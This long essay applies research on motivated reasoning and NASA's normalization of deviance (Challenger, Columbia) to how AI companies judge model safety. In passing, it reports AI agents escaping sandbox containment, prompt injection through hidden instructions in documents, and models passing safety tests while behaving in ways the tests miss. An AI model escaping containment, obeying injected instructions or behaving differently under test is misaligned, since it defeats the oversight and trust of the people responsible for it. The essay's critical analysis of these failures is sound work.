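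Kunda's account predicts that a manager who wants to launch a model will have trouble believing it is safe if it fails every trial. If it passes some trials and fails others, she can find plenty of evidence to justify that belief.

### Why ambiguous evidence leaves the most room

Most people rate themselves above average on many good qualities. David Dunning and two colleagues, whose work Kunda reviewed, found that people do this more for vague qualities such as sensitivity, which they can each define to fit their own strengths. The tendency shrank when the researchers gave people a specific definition.

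More information doesn't necessarily reduce this bias, because it also gives people more facts to choose from. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had pairs negotiate under the threat of a strike that would be costly for both. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured itself, and background information about the dispute made this worse.

Two later experiments show how ambiguity affects this bias. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock. Participants were worse at recognizing the patterns linked to a shock, especially when the patterns were hard to make out. Higher pay for correct answers didn't significantly reduce the effect. Kai Barron, in *Belief updating* (2021), gave people a financial stake in an uncertain outcome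 and let them revise their estimates using signals of known reliability. On average they came close to the mathematically correct answer, and gave good news no more weight than bad. So a financial interest doesn't always distort belief. Barron's participants had little to interpret, so Kunda's account would lead us to expect little bias.

People who judge the risks of AI have to interpret much more. They have no record of past cases from which to calculate how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and by the time anyone understands one model well, its developer has usually released another. Even a clear failure can support opposite conclusions. OpenAI took its model's escape from the sandbox as support for iterative deployment, but a critic could take it as a sign that such models are too dangerous to use. Neither reading is unreasonable, and someone with a stake in the answer could sincerely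 believe the convenient one.

Like "sensitive", the word "safe" is open to interpretation. It can mean safer than the previous model, safer than a competitor's, or safe enough given the benefits. Some evidence is less open to interpretation, such as a count of serious misbehaviour in 54,000 coding tasks or a test result compared with a numerical limit the company set beforehand. But somebody still has to decide what limit is low enough and whether the tasks resemble real use.

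### Giving people an interest by chance

To show that a financial interest changes beliefs, researchers have to give the interest to some people and not to others, then find out what each group privately thinks. The economist David Autor describes the best-known experiment of this kind in his MIT lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, both wrote down what they thought a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what a real judge had awarded. They earned a dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the award.

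The pair then had half an hour to divide $10, with each dollar standing for $10,000. Delay cost both sides legal fees. If they didn't agree in that time, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and both paid still higher fees. Both therefore had good reason to guess accurately and to settle.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, reports an experiment in which pairs of participants tried to settle a motorcyclist's lawsuit against a driver. Half the participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony. The others learned only after they had read it and written down their guesses of what the judge would award. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, the motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by about $18,600 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who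 learned their roles later, the gap was about $6,900, and only 6% failed to settle.

The order in which people learned their role and read the testimony mattered because those who already had a side read the testimony differently. Hard bargaining alone shouldn't have produced this effect, since everyone knew their role by the time they negotiated. As Autor puts it, it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to selective evaluation of information. It reports an experiment in which asking each side to list the weaknesses of its own case cut the rate of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. Telling people about the bias didn't help, because they expected to find it in their opponents.

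Autor reasonably objects that the participants were inexperienced, the stakes were tiny, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Babcock and Loewenstein also studied experienced negotiators in Pennsylvania's school districts. Teachers' unions and school boards each named the districts they considered comparable to their own, and the unions named districts where teachers earned more. But negotiators have a tactical reason to exaggerate, so they may not have believed what they told the researchers.

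The lawsuit experiment gave people a whole role to play, whereas *Bribing the Self* (2020), by Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen, isolated the effect of money. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and could earn a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned which investment paid the commission before they privately judged the two, and others learned only afterward. An adviser willing to lie for money could do so in either group, but those who knew from the start were markedly more likely to recommend the investment that paid them. They could persuade themselves that it was better, while advisers who had already judged the other investment better had to contradict that judgment to earn the commission.

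This is the most direct evidence that sincere motivated reasoning and cynical rationalization are different processes, and that many people find the sincere kind easier. It also suggests that a company should ask its safety reviewers for a judgment before they know what a delay would cost, though this is hard to arrange when everyone knows the launch date.

Auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked people to act as buyers or sellers of a company, or as auditors for either side. All of them received the same information. The sellers' auditors valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did, both in public and in private, even though the researchers rewarded accuracy in the private judgments. If the auditors had only been adjusting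 their reports to please a client, their private valuations should have been closer together than their public ones.

These people were playing auditors, but an earlier experiment, which Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), tested professionals. In it, 139 auditors judged whether questionable accounts complied with the rules. They were about 30% more likely to say the accounts did when they imagined that the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an outside investor. An imagined client is a weak incentive, so this result is better evidence about the effect of taking a side than of being paid to take it. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper used real incentives, varying how experienced loan officers in India were paid, and found evidence that pay schemes distorted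 the officers' assessments of credit risk.

People can also come to believe a position because they have to argue for it. *Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, tested this at international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. Debaters answered factual questions related to the motion and were paid for accuracy. Their factual beliefs shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident that it was right. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Debaters know that their side was chosen at random and that they will argue the opposite case next week, whereas a company's spokesperson makes the same case for years.

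### What Wall Street's managers did with their own homes

Laboratory studies can show that a financial interest changes what people believe, but not whether people in a real industry believed in what they were selling. Three economists found a way to investigate this question in the American housing bubble. In the years before the crash of 2007–2009, Wall Street firms bought mortgages, bundled them into securities and sold these to investors. The official inquiry's report later said that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions", which suggests that insiders knew the danger and carried on.

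Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, examined the homes that such insiders bought for themselves. These purchases reveal what the insiders believed about house prices, apart from the incentives of their jobs. A trader's public optimism may only be salesmanship, but the job gives a trader no reason to lose money on a house. A house is a large part of most families' wealth, even at a trader's income, so someone who expects prices to collapse has a strong reason to sell a holiday home, or at least not to buy one.

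The researchers chose 400 middle managers from the attendance list of the mortgage-securities industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents and managing directors who traded these securities and were responsible for understanding their prices. Public property records showed which homes each had bought and sold. For comparison, the researchers looked up the same records for 400 stock analysts who worked for similar firms but didn't cover housebuilders, and for 400 lawyers outside property law.

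Between 2004 and 2006, the managers added to their housing exposure, especially by buying second homes and trading up to more expensive ones. If they had seen the crash coming, they should instead have sold homes, or at least bought fewer than the analysts and lawyers did. The difference between the managers and these other groups was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was worse, than around New York. Over the whole decade, the managers' housing investments did significantly worse than those of the other groups, and managers at firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis did particularly badly.

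Another possible explanation is that the managers, who were earning large bonuses, simply wanted nicer houses, whatever they thought about prices. The comparison with stock analysts partly addresses this, because the analysts also had good years. The researchers checked whether managers had been cautious relative to their incomes and found little sign of it, although their income data were noisy. Many of the homes bought in the boom were sold again soon afterwards, which would be odd if the buyers had knowingly overpaid for somewhere they wanted to live. Managers could also have protected themselves with bets against housing that wouldn't appear in property records, but such bets were difficult and expensive to make.

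A more serious limit is that a trader's decision to buy a house indicates only what he believed about house prices in general. He could expect prices to keep rising and still know that a particular bundle of mortgages was rubbish. In emails that came out in later lawsuits, some people in the business described their own products in similar terms. Cheng and colleagues say that their study doesn't isolate beliefs about the riskiest borrowers, and an average over 400 people can't show that any one of them acted in good faith.

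The study also doesn't establish why the managers were optimistic. They may have reasoned themselves into optimism because their bonuses depended on it, or they may have gone into mortgage securities because they were already optimistic about housing. The bubble may also have been hard for anyone to recognize. The study acknowledges that its tests don't distinguish between reasons why managers were unaware. Still, the result counts strongly against the idea that people close to a disaster must have known about it.

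No one has run the same test on AI developers, and their shareholdings would be weaker evidence of what they believe than home ownership. The owner of an overpriced house bears the loss himself, but an AI executive's shares can rise after a successful launch even if he privately thinks it slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe, because most of that risk falls on other people.

### Moral seduction

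The experiments described so far last an hour or two, but a financial interest can influence a person's judgment over a whole career. Moore, Bazerman, Tanlu and Philip Tetlock called this gradual process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). They were trying to explain the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, in which respected auditors had approved misleading accounts. They argued that professionals rarely face the clear choice between honesty and a fee that the usual view of corruption assumes, and are often unaware of how far their conflicts of interest have compromised them.

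Suppose a client wants to record some revenue early. The rules are vague, the sum is small, and the auditor agrees. The next year the client wants to do the same with a larger sum. If the auditor objects now, he has to explain why he didn't object before, and perhaps admit that last year's accounts were wrong. To agree again, he only has to stretch a judgment he has already defended slightly further. After several years he may be approving accounts he would have rejected on his first day.

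Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for Enron. With that much at stake every year, Andersen had a reason to make each small concession. But moral seduction can't explain everything that happened there. Andersen employees shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, which is difficult to do without suspecting that something is wrong. People who drift into trouble while sincerely believing in their own judgment may become cynical once they realize what has happened.

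The theory draws on well-supported findings about how people defend earlier decisions, but there is less evidence for the whole process because few researchers can follow professionals for years. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues found that people were more likely to cheat when the opportunities grew gradually than when a large one came suddenly. The experiment was short and measured conduct, so it doesn't show that the participants' beliefs about right and wrong had changed.

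The same steps are easy to imagine at an AI company. A team releases a model with one evaluation unfinished because the remaining risk looks small, and nothing goes wrong. At the next launch, two evaluations are unfinished. A team member who insists on waiting must now explain why this release is different from the last one, which she approved.

### Status, interesting work and belonging

Motivated reasoning doesn't require a financial interest. Most of the experiments that Kunda reviewed didn't pay participants for reaching the conclusion they favoured. Participants wanted to think well of themselves, to be healthy, or to have a pleasant evening. In one study, people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers after learning that they would go on a date with one of them. They attended most to their future date, remembered the most about that person, and liked that person best. In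 another study, participants whose reward depended on a partner's performance spent longer on the partner's description of himself and liked him more, as long as the description didn't contradict their expectations of him.

People at AI companies depend on one another in much the same way. They also get to work on hard problems with the newest models, and governments ask for their advice. Someone who concludes that the company's releases are dangerous puts all of this at risk, and may have to tell friends that they are doing harm. That conclusion is even harder to accept for people who joined to make AI safe. According to Kunda, people change their attitudes most readily when they would otherwise have to see themselves as bad or foolish. An idealist may therefore have a stronger motive to believe in the company than a colleague who came for the salary, and she would still have that motive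 if she owned no shares.

Some of these motives bias people against release. A safety researcher gains standing by discovering a danger, and a critic who has predicted disaster for years has a reputation to protect.

Defenders of the companies also argue that executives and their families live in the same world as everyone else, so they would hardly build something they expected to kill them. This is a good argument that executives don't secretly expect catastrophe, but a much weaker one that they have judged the risk correctly. Kunda found that people with a personal stake in a question examine the evidence more thoroughly but can still be biased. The participants in Engelmann's experiment were worst at seeing what they were afraid of.

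### Bias or a different starting point

People who begin with different beliefs can read the same evidence differently without any bias. If a thermometer gives one strange reading, someone who has long found it reliable will sensibly doubt the reading, while someone who thinks it is cheap will sensibly doubt the thermometer. Researchers often show the same information to people on opposite political sides and take the difference in their reactions as proof of motivated reasoning. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand objected in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that the two sides differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want, so this design can't separate the effects of beliefs from those of desires.

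The standard rule for revising beliefs, Bayes' theorem, shows how deep the problem goes. In terms of odds it is:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose two reviewers read about a failed safety trial, and both think the failure is four times as likely if the model is unsafe. Anna began with even odds that the model is safe, so she should now put the odds at 1 to 4, a 20% chance that it is safe. But she wants the launch to go ahead, and this bias multiplies her odds in favour of safety by four, so she ends at 50%. Ben has no stake in the launch. He began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of safety because the last several models were fine, and he also ends at 50%.

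A second failed trial won't reveal the influence of Anna's wish. If it adds the same factor of four to whatever the whole body of evidence supports, she and Ben will both fall to 20%, because her wish has exactly the same effect as a more optimistic starting point. The political scientist Andrew Little set out this equivalence in general form in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). Asking people for their starting beliefs doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a wish may already have shaped them.

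Changing the motive and leaving everything else alone helps rule out prior beliefs as the explanation. If a coin toss decides who plays the motorcyclist, people who distrust motorcyclists will be spread evenly across both sides, and any large difference in their average judgments must come from the role. The lawsuit experiment, the advisers' commissions, the auditors' roles, the loan officers' pay and the debating competitions all avoid the objection this way. The coffee study doesn't fully avoid it, since heavy coffee drinkers chose their own habit and may always have thought it harmless. In a related study, Kunda partly addressed this problem by using an article that said caffeine was dangerous for women. Heavy coffee drinkers were less convinced than light ones only if they were women and the danger was serious, although men presumably began with similar beliefs about caffeine.

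Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2024) tested for motivated reasoning without assigning people motives. Participants first gave a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, for example about crime under a particular president. They then got a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, and judged whether it came from a reliable source. Since their own estimates made both messages equally plausible, unbiased participants should have trusted them equally. Participants put more trust in messages that suited their party.

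Random assignment rules out differences in starting belief, but a role can still change more than what a person wants to be true. A debater spends her preparation time collecting arguments for one side, and might move towards that side simply because those are the arguments she knows. The same could be true of someone who reads testimony as the motorcyclist. This is less of a concern in the commission experiment, since every adviser had the same job and only the money and its timing differed.

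The objection also applies to the Wall Street study, because the managers weren't randomly assigned to mortgage trading. The study can show what they believed, but not why. The staff of AI companies chose their employers too, and people who already thought AI could be developed safely are more likely to apply. Their confidence, including what AI researchers report in surveys, is therefore not enough to tell whether money has influenced them. But even if money didn't cause their initial belief, an outsider who doesn't share it still needs to see the test results, because the company's conclusion depends on that belief as well as on the evidence.

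### What has replicated, and who has been studied

Later researchers have weakened some of the evidence Kunda used. She relied heavily on experiments in which people argued against their own opinion and then moved towards the position they had argued for. This seemed to happen only when they felt free to refuse. Kunda took that as evidence of a motive, because if arguing alone changed people's opinions, it would do so whether or not they felt free to refuse. David Vaidis and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). People who wrote an essay against their own view did shift towards the essay's position, but feeling free to refuse made no detectable difference. This removes the main reason for thinking that a threatened self-image caused the shift.

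Later experiments have also cast doubt on a famous study of capital punishment. In 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that favoured their view and one that went against it. They criticized the unwelcome study more and ended up further apart. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no such backlash in three large experiments, one of them on capital punishment, reported in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018). People on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence. This fits Kunda's claim that reality limits what people can believe, and it is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade people at AI companies with data.

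It is also not clear that clever people are better at fooling themselves, though critics of technology companies often say so. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested a large representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical skill and politically motivated reasoning.

People who acquire a stake before they look at ambiguous evidence tend to judge it in their own favour, even in private and even when they are paid to be accurate. This finding has held up better because different researchers have reached it with different methods. The size of the effect is much less certain. It was smaller among experienced debaters than in the laboratory, and it didn't appear in Barron's experiment, where the evidence was clear.

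None of these studies tested the staff of an AI company. Applying them to OpenAI or Anthropic means assuming that engineers and executives are prone to the same bias as students, auditors, debaters and mortgage traders. That is plausible, since the bias has appeared in such different groups, but AI developers might be less biased if their work trains them to look for their own mistakes, or more biased because their stakes are so much larger. A company could test its own reviewers for the bias at fairly little expense. It could give the same anonymized test report to two randomly chosen groups, tell one group beforehand that the model was the company's next product and the other that it was a competitor's, and compare how safe each group judged the model to be.

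## Normalization of deviance: how an organization comes to accept danger in good faith

In most experiments on financial interest, one person judges one body of evidence. In a company, the people who judge a new product usually start from what their colleagues decided about the last one, so a bad judgment can pass from one decision to the next even if nobody strongly wants to believe it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 after engineers had warned against it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. She called the process that led to it the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept as normal what it once treated as a warning under its own standards.

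### How damaged seals became an acceptable risk

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift each shuttle into orbit. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments, and rubber-like O-rings sealed the joints so that hot gas couldn't escape. The engineers who designed the joints did not expect the rings to erode, but some boosters came back from flights with eroded rings.

Vaughan reconstructed what happened next from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes a sequence that recurred from one launch to the next. Engineers found damage on a returned booster and treated it as a sign of possible danger. They concluded from tests and calculations that the joint could tolerate that much erosion, classed it as an "acceptable risk", and recommended the next flight. When that flight returned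 safely, the erosion they had accepted became the standard for judging later erosion.

Most launches caused no damage, which made the problem harder to notice than if it had steadily worsened. Sometimes engineers fixed a fault and several clean flights followed, so the fix seemed to have worked. At other times they traced the damage to circumstances that were unlikely to recur. By the time damage had become frequent, they were used to it. Vaughan calls this "an incremental descent into poor judgment."

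The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), examined one of the arguments for continuing to fly. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three." Feynman answered that engineers build in a safety factor to cover loads and flaws they haven't foreseen. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

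Feynman found that standards had also slipped for the shuttle's main engines, which had a different design and different problems. NASA had begun with a rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice as long as the time it wanted to certify. When turbine blades began to crack, the earliest known crack appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then made that the limit, which left no margin. Finally, officials argued that a cracked blade wasn't a failure unless it broke completely, and Feynman wrote that with this definition "no engine has yet failed."

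### Production pressure and structural secrecy

NASA had persuaded Congress to pay for the shuttle by promising a reusable "space bus" that would largely fund itself by carrying satellites, so the shuttle's income depended on how often it flew. In the usual account of the disaster, managers under this pressure knowingly sacrificed safety to stay on schedule.

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan argues that the pressure acted on people earlier, by changing which options seemed reasonable. Engineers learn in training that every design is a compromise between safety, cost and time. The booster engineers didn't fully understand why the joints behaved as they did, but finding out would have meant stopping flights for a long time, and nobody thought the evidence justified that. A booster manager told Vaughan in 1992 that he had spent far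 more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because if the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive equipment. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said.

His superiors might have seen the danger if they had known what he knew. NASA had a four-stage review before each launch to inform them. The engineers responsible for each component had to defend their assessment while people from outside the group looked for flaws in it. But a shuttle had too many parts for the people at the top to study each one closely. At the lowest stage, reviewers argued all day over thick packets of charts. By the top stage, the booster assessment had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the contradictory data. Reviewers could challenge only what the engineers presented, and outside safety inspectors visited too rarely to notice a trend themselves.

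Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The division of labour and reporting lines kept decision-makers from seeing how serious the problem was, although nobody hid it. The reviews may have made matters worse, since each one added more signatures to the engineers' conclusion but no independent evidence for it.

### The night before the launch

NASA had already approved the Challenger launch when the forecast changed. The new forecast was for an overnight low of 22°F (−5.5°C), and 34 people in three places joined a teleconference to discuss it, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Thiokol's engineers, in Utah, feared that the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing. They advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

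Thiokol's engineers presented their case against launching badly. Expensive launch preparations would begin at midnight, so they set an early deadline, divided up the charts, and faxed them without checking them together. NASA managers found errors that contradicted the argument and criticized it more harshly than usual. Thiokol's group then left the call to confer privately. Its managers overruled the engineers, returned to the call, and recommended a launch.

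The people at the other two sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people there had been expecting them to stop the launch. According to Vaughan, all but one of the Thiokol engineers left the call expecting the launch, which took place at 36°F, to cause more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. The exception had said nothing because NASA's customs about who could speak seemed to exclude him.

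The engineers had the data to convince NASA, though several said later that they hadn't. After the accident, two investigators who weren't engineers compared temperature and booster damage across all the launches and found a clear link between damage and cold. Nobody had made that comparison the night before the launch. NASA's demand for rigorous numbers was a sensible rule for people who wanted to launch, but that night it worked against those who wanted to wait.

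### Why Vaughan gave up the amoral calculator

Vaughan was looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and she began her study expecting to find amoral calculators, managers who knowingly weigh harm against profit and choose profit. NASA seemed a good case because, although it wasn't a business, it competed for money, and the commission had reported that its managers broke rules and suppressed information to launch on time.

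She checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own rules and found that managers had followed the rules each time. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage, then waived it before every remaining flight that year. Commission members were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore." At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review of a component, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception after that review.

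She found similar misunderstandings elsewhere. Feynman had been astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but NASA used them on the charts for other components too, because its procedures required engineers to say whether the remaining risk was acceptable. In a 1985 memo, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned of "catastrophe," but that was also NASA's official category for the effect of a booster joint failure, a category it gave to more than 700 other parts as well.

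The engineers' record is better evidence of sincerity than compliance with the rules, which a cynic could also follow, because the engineers had less to gain from keeping to the schedule. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the assessments that justified earlier flights, and until the night before the launch even Boisjoly had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk. The commission missed much of this agreement because, of the 15 working engineers on that night's conference call, it heard testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. Booster engineers had also won a two-month delay before an earlier flight, so NASA didn't always put the schedule first. And a calculating manager would have had to weigh the damage a disaster would do to an agency that had put a schoolteacher aboard for publicity.

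Vaughan relied partly on testimony that people gave after the accident, when they had reputations to protect. When she sent them her draft, nearly all of them accepted her interpretation, but it was also more favorable to them than the commission's. The documents written before the accident are more reliable and support her main point that engineers and managers had together come to accept the erosion.

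Vaughan allows that amoral calculation can happen. Her 1998 article cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, in which only two showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. She also discusses executives in the electrical equipment industry who conspired to fix prices, knowing it was illegal but considering it normal because it was the custom in their industry. People can therefore come to see a practice as normal while still knowing that outsiders would object, and they may lie to outsiders about it even though it no longer troubles them.

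### Feynman's two explanations

Feynman was less sure what NASA's senior managers believed. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. But of nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that even with special care nobody could get the rate down to 1 in 1,000.

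Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. The cynical one was that they may have been trying to assure the government of NASA's perfection "in order to ensure the supply of funds." The other, compatible with good faith, was that they may have "sincerely believed it to be true," which he thought would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" between them and their engineers. He didn't choose between the two, though he did write that officials had "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion.

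Structural secrecy makes the second explanation easier to believe, because a manager who saw two pages on the boosters might well have missed what worried the engineers. But Feynman and Vaughan disagree about how reasonable the decisions were. Feynman compared NASA to someone playing Russian roulette who takes comfort from surviving the first shot. Vaughan rejects the comparison because engineers analysed the damage each time and found their analysis convincing.

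Both can be right, because an analysis can convince people and still be poor. NASA predicted erosion with a curve fitted to scattered data points, some of them twice as high as the curve. In Bernard Williams's terms, the engineers had Sincerity but fell short on Accuracy.

The thousandfold gap between the two estimates also complicates Vaughan's finding that engineers and managers agreed. An engineer who thinks the risk is 1 in 100 may call it acceptable for an experimental spacecraft, and a manager who thinks it is 1 in 100,000 can sign the same form. Feynman collected some of his figures after the accident, when engineers had reason to be more pessimistic. But if they held similar views before it, they and the managers agreed that the risk was acceptable while disagreeing greatly about its size.

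### Culture or power

One objection to Vaughan's account, associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that it attributes to culture a decision better explained by power. On the night before the launch, the engineers who knew most about the joints opposed it. NASA, their employer's customer, pressed for a different answer, and managers with authority over the engineers gave it. If a shared culture explains this, those who approved the launch seem no more responsible than those who opposed it. Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, had a related complaint, telling Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets."

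Vaughan's best answer is that her account does include power, but attributes most of it to more senior people acting years earlier. She says the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders "set up the tragedy" through political bargains. They promised routine, cheap spaceflight, handed much of the work to contractors, and let civilians fly to promote the agency. Blaming a few middle managers hides these decisions. The people who made them didn't intend any harm either.

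This answer explains well where the pressure came from, but it is weaker on the private discussion at Thiokol. Culture may explain why the managers thought it proper to overrule their engineers, but they were able to because they were in charge. Still, Perrow's objection is more about blame than sincerity, since a manager can use his authority to impose a view he honestly holds.

The shuttle's flight software is evidence that NASA's culture didn't make the outcome inevitable. An independent group took an adversarial attitude to the programmers, tested their software as a customer would, and treated any error as very serious. Feynman saw no sign there of the gradual self-deception he had found with the boosters and engines, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests.

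### What the Columbia investigation added

Vaughan ended her 1996 book by warning that NASA was again short of money and that economy and production were once more its priorities. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

The accident board consulted Vaughan and concluded that the two disasters had similar causes at three levels: political and budget decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders; the agency's structure and safety system; and the everyday judgments of managers and engineers. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that NASA treated the shuttle as operational although it was still experimental. The shuttle returned from every mission with some unexpected damage, so neither eroded O-rings nor falling foam stood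 out as a signal of danger.

Columbia is important evidence because a different part failed after many of the people in charge had changed, so the managers of 1986 can't have been the whole problem. But a second accident was not surprising in itself. If each flight had a 1 in 100 risk of losing the shuttle, the chance of at least one loss in the 88 flights after Challenger, up to and including Columbia, was about 59%. The way the accident happened supports Vaughan's theory more than the fact that it happened, though the board's agreement with her wasn't fully independent, since it knew her work and had her help.

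### What 24 safe flights could show

Challenger was the 25th shuttle launch, so NASA had 24 flights without disaster behind it. To see how much reassurance that justified, suppose every flight carries the same risk p of losing the shuttle, and that the flights are independent of one another. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. The usual upper bound is the risk at which so lucky a run would have had only a 5% chance:

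(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

At the conventional 95% confidence level, 24 flights without a loss rule out only risks above about 12% per flight, or one loss in every eight or nine launches. Dividing three by the number of flights gives roughly the same limit. To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 from flight records alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take more than 800 years at one launch a day.

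The record was also nearly useless for deciding whether the managers or the engineers were right. NASA had a 79% chance of 24 safe flights if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers thought, and an almost 100% chance if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers thought. By Bayes' rule, the record raises the odds in favor of the managers' figure by a factor of only 1.27. Somebody who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up 56% confident in the managers'.

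Counting safe flights also leaves out NASA's best evidence. Feynman pointed out that when a risk isn't tiny, flights will usually show troubles and near failures before a disaster. The eroded rings were such a warning, but a simple count includes flights with eroded rings as ordinary successes.

Even the weak bound of 12% holds only if the risk stays the same. The risk rose for Challenger, which launched in unusual cold. A constant risk is much less plausible for AI models, because developers build each new one to do things that its predecessors couldn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a catastrophe starts close to zero, doubles with each model, and reaches 8% with the 24th. There would still be about an 85% chance that all 24 releases went well, but the 25th would carry a risk of 16%, well above the 12% bound.

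Developers can still learn a great deal about common failures from past releases, because millions of people use each model. They learn much less about harm that only a more capable model could cause. The case for iterative deployment assumes that successive models are alike, which a long run of safe releases can't establish.

### Applying the idea to AI companies

In December 2025, Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to a narrower problem. In passages quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), he argues that companies have come to trust the output of language models that don't reliably follow instructions. Attackers can make this worse through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Companies still let models take consequential actions and gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time." Rehberger argues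 that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

Past success is even less reassuring about attacks than about O-ring failures, because an attacker can wait until a model has access to something worth stealing. A period without attacks may only mean that nobody has yet had a good enough reason to try.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* as the first sustained application of Vaughan's idea to the leading AI companies. They identify four mechanisms in past disasters and argue that all four now operate at these companies at once. The companies could therefore complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice.

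The first mechanism is production pressure. Barkett and colleagues say that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, has shifted the burden of proof, so that people who want to delay a release must show that it is dangerous. Few would deny the competition, but the paper supports the claim about the burden of proof largely with general writing about AI races, some of it from 2018 or earlier, and doesn't examine how a company decided on any particular release.

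They also argue that past success creates false assurance, because companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. They cite research on models that passed standard tests while behaving in worrying ways the tests weren't designed to catch, and OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped containment. This is good evidence that tests miss dangers, but weaker evidence that companies have relaxed because nothing terrible has happened so far.

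On structural secrecy, they note that safety teams, product teams and executives have different incentives and see different information. Their main evidence is that safety researchers have left several companies and said publicly that products took priority. But some of those researchers may have raised their concerns with executives before leaving. If the executives heard the warnings and overruled them, the problem was power, as Perrow might say, rather than information failing to reach the top.

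Barkett and colleagues consider the fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, perhaps the most advanced. AI companies write their own safety policies, carry out many of the tests and decide whether they have passed. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of its safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator. The comparison is fair about who does the checking, and the companies' published policies are direct evidence for it. "Erosion" is less accurate, because AI companies have never had a regulator as established as Boeing's.

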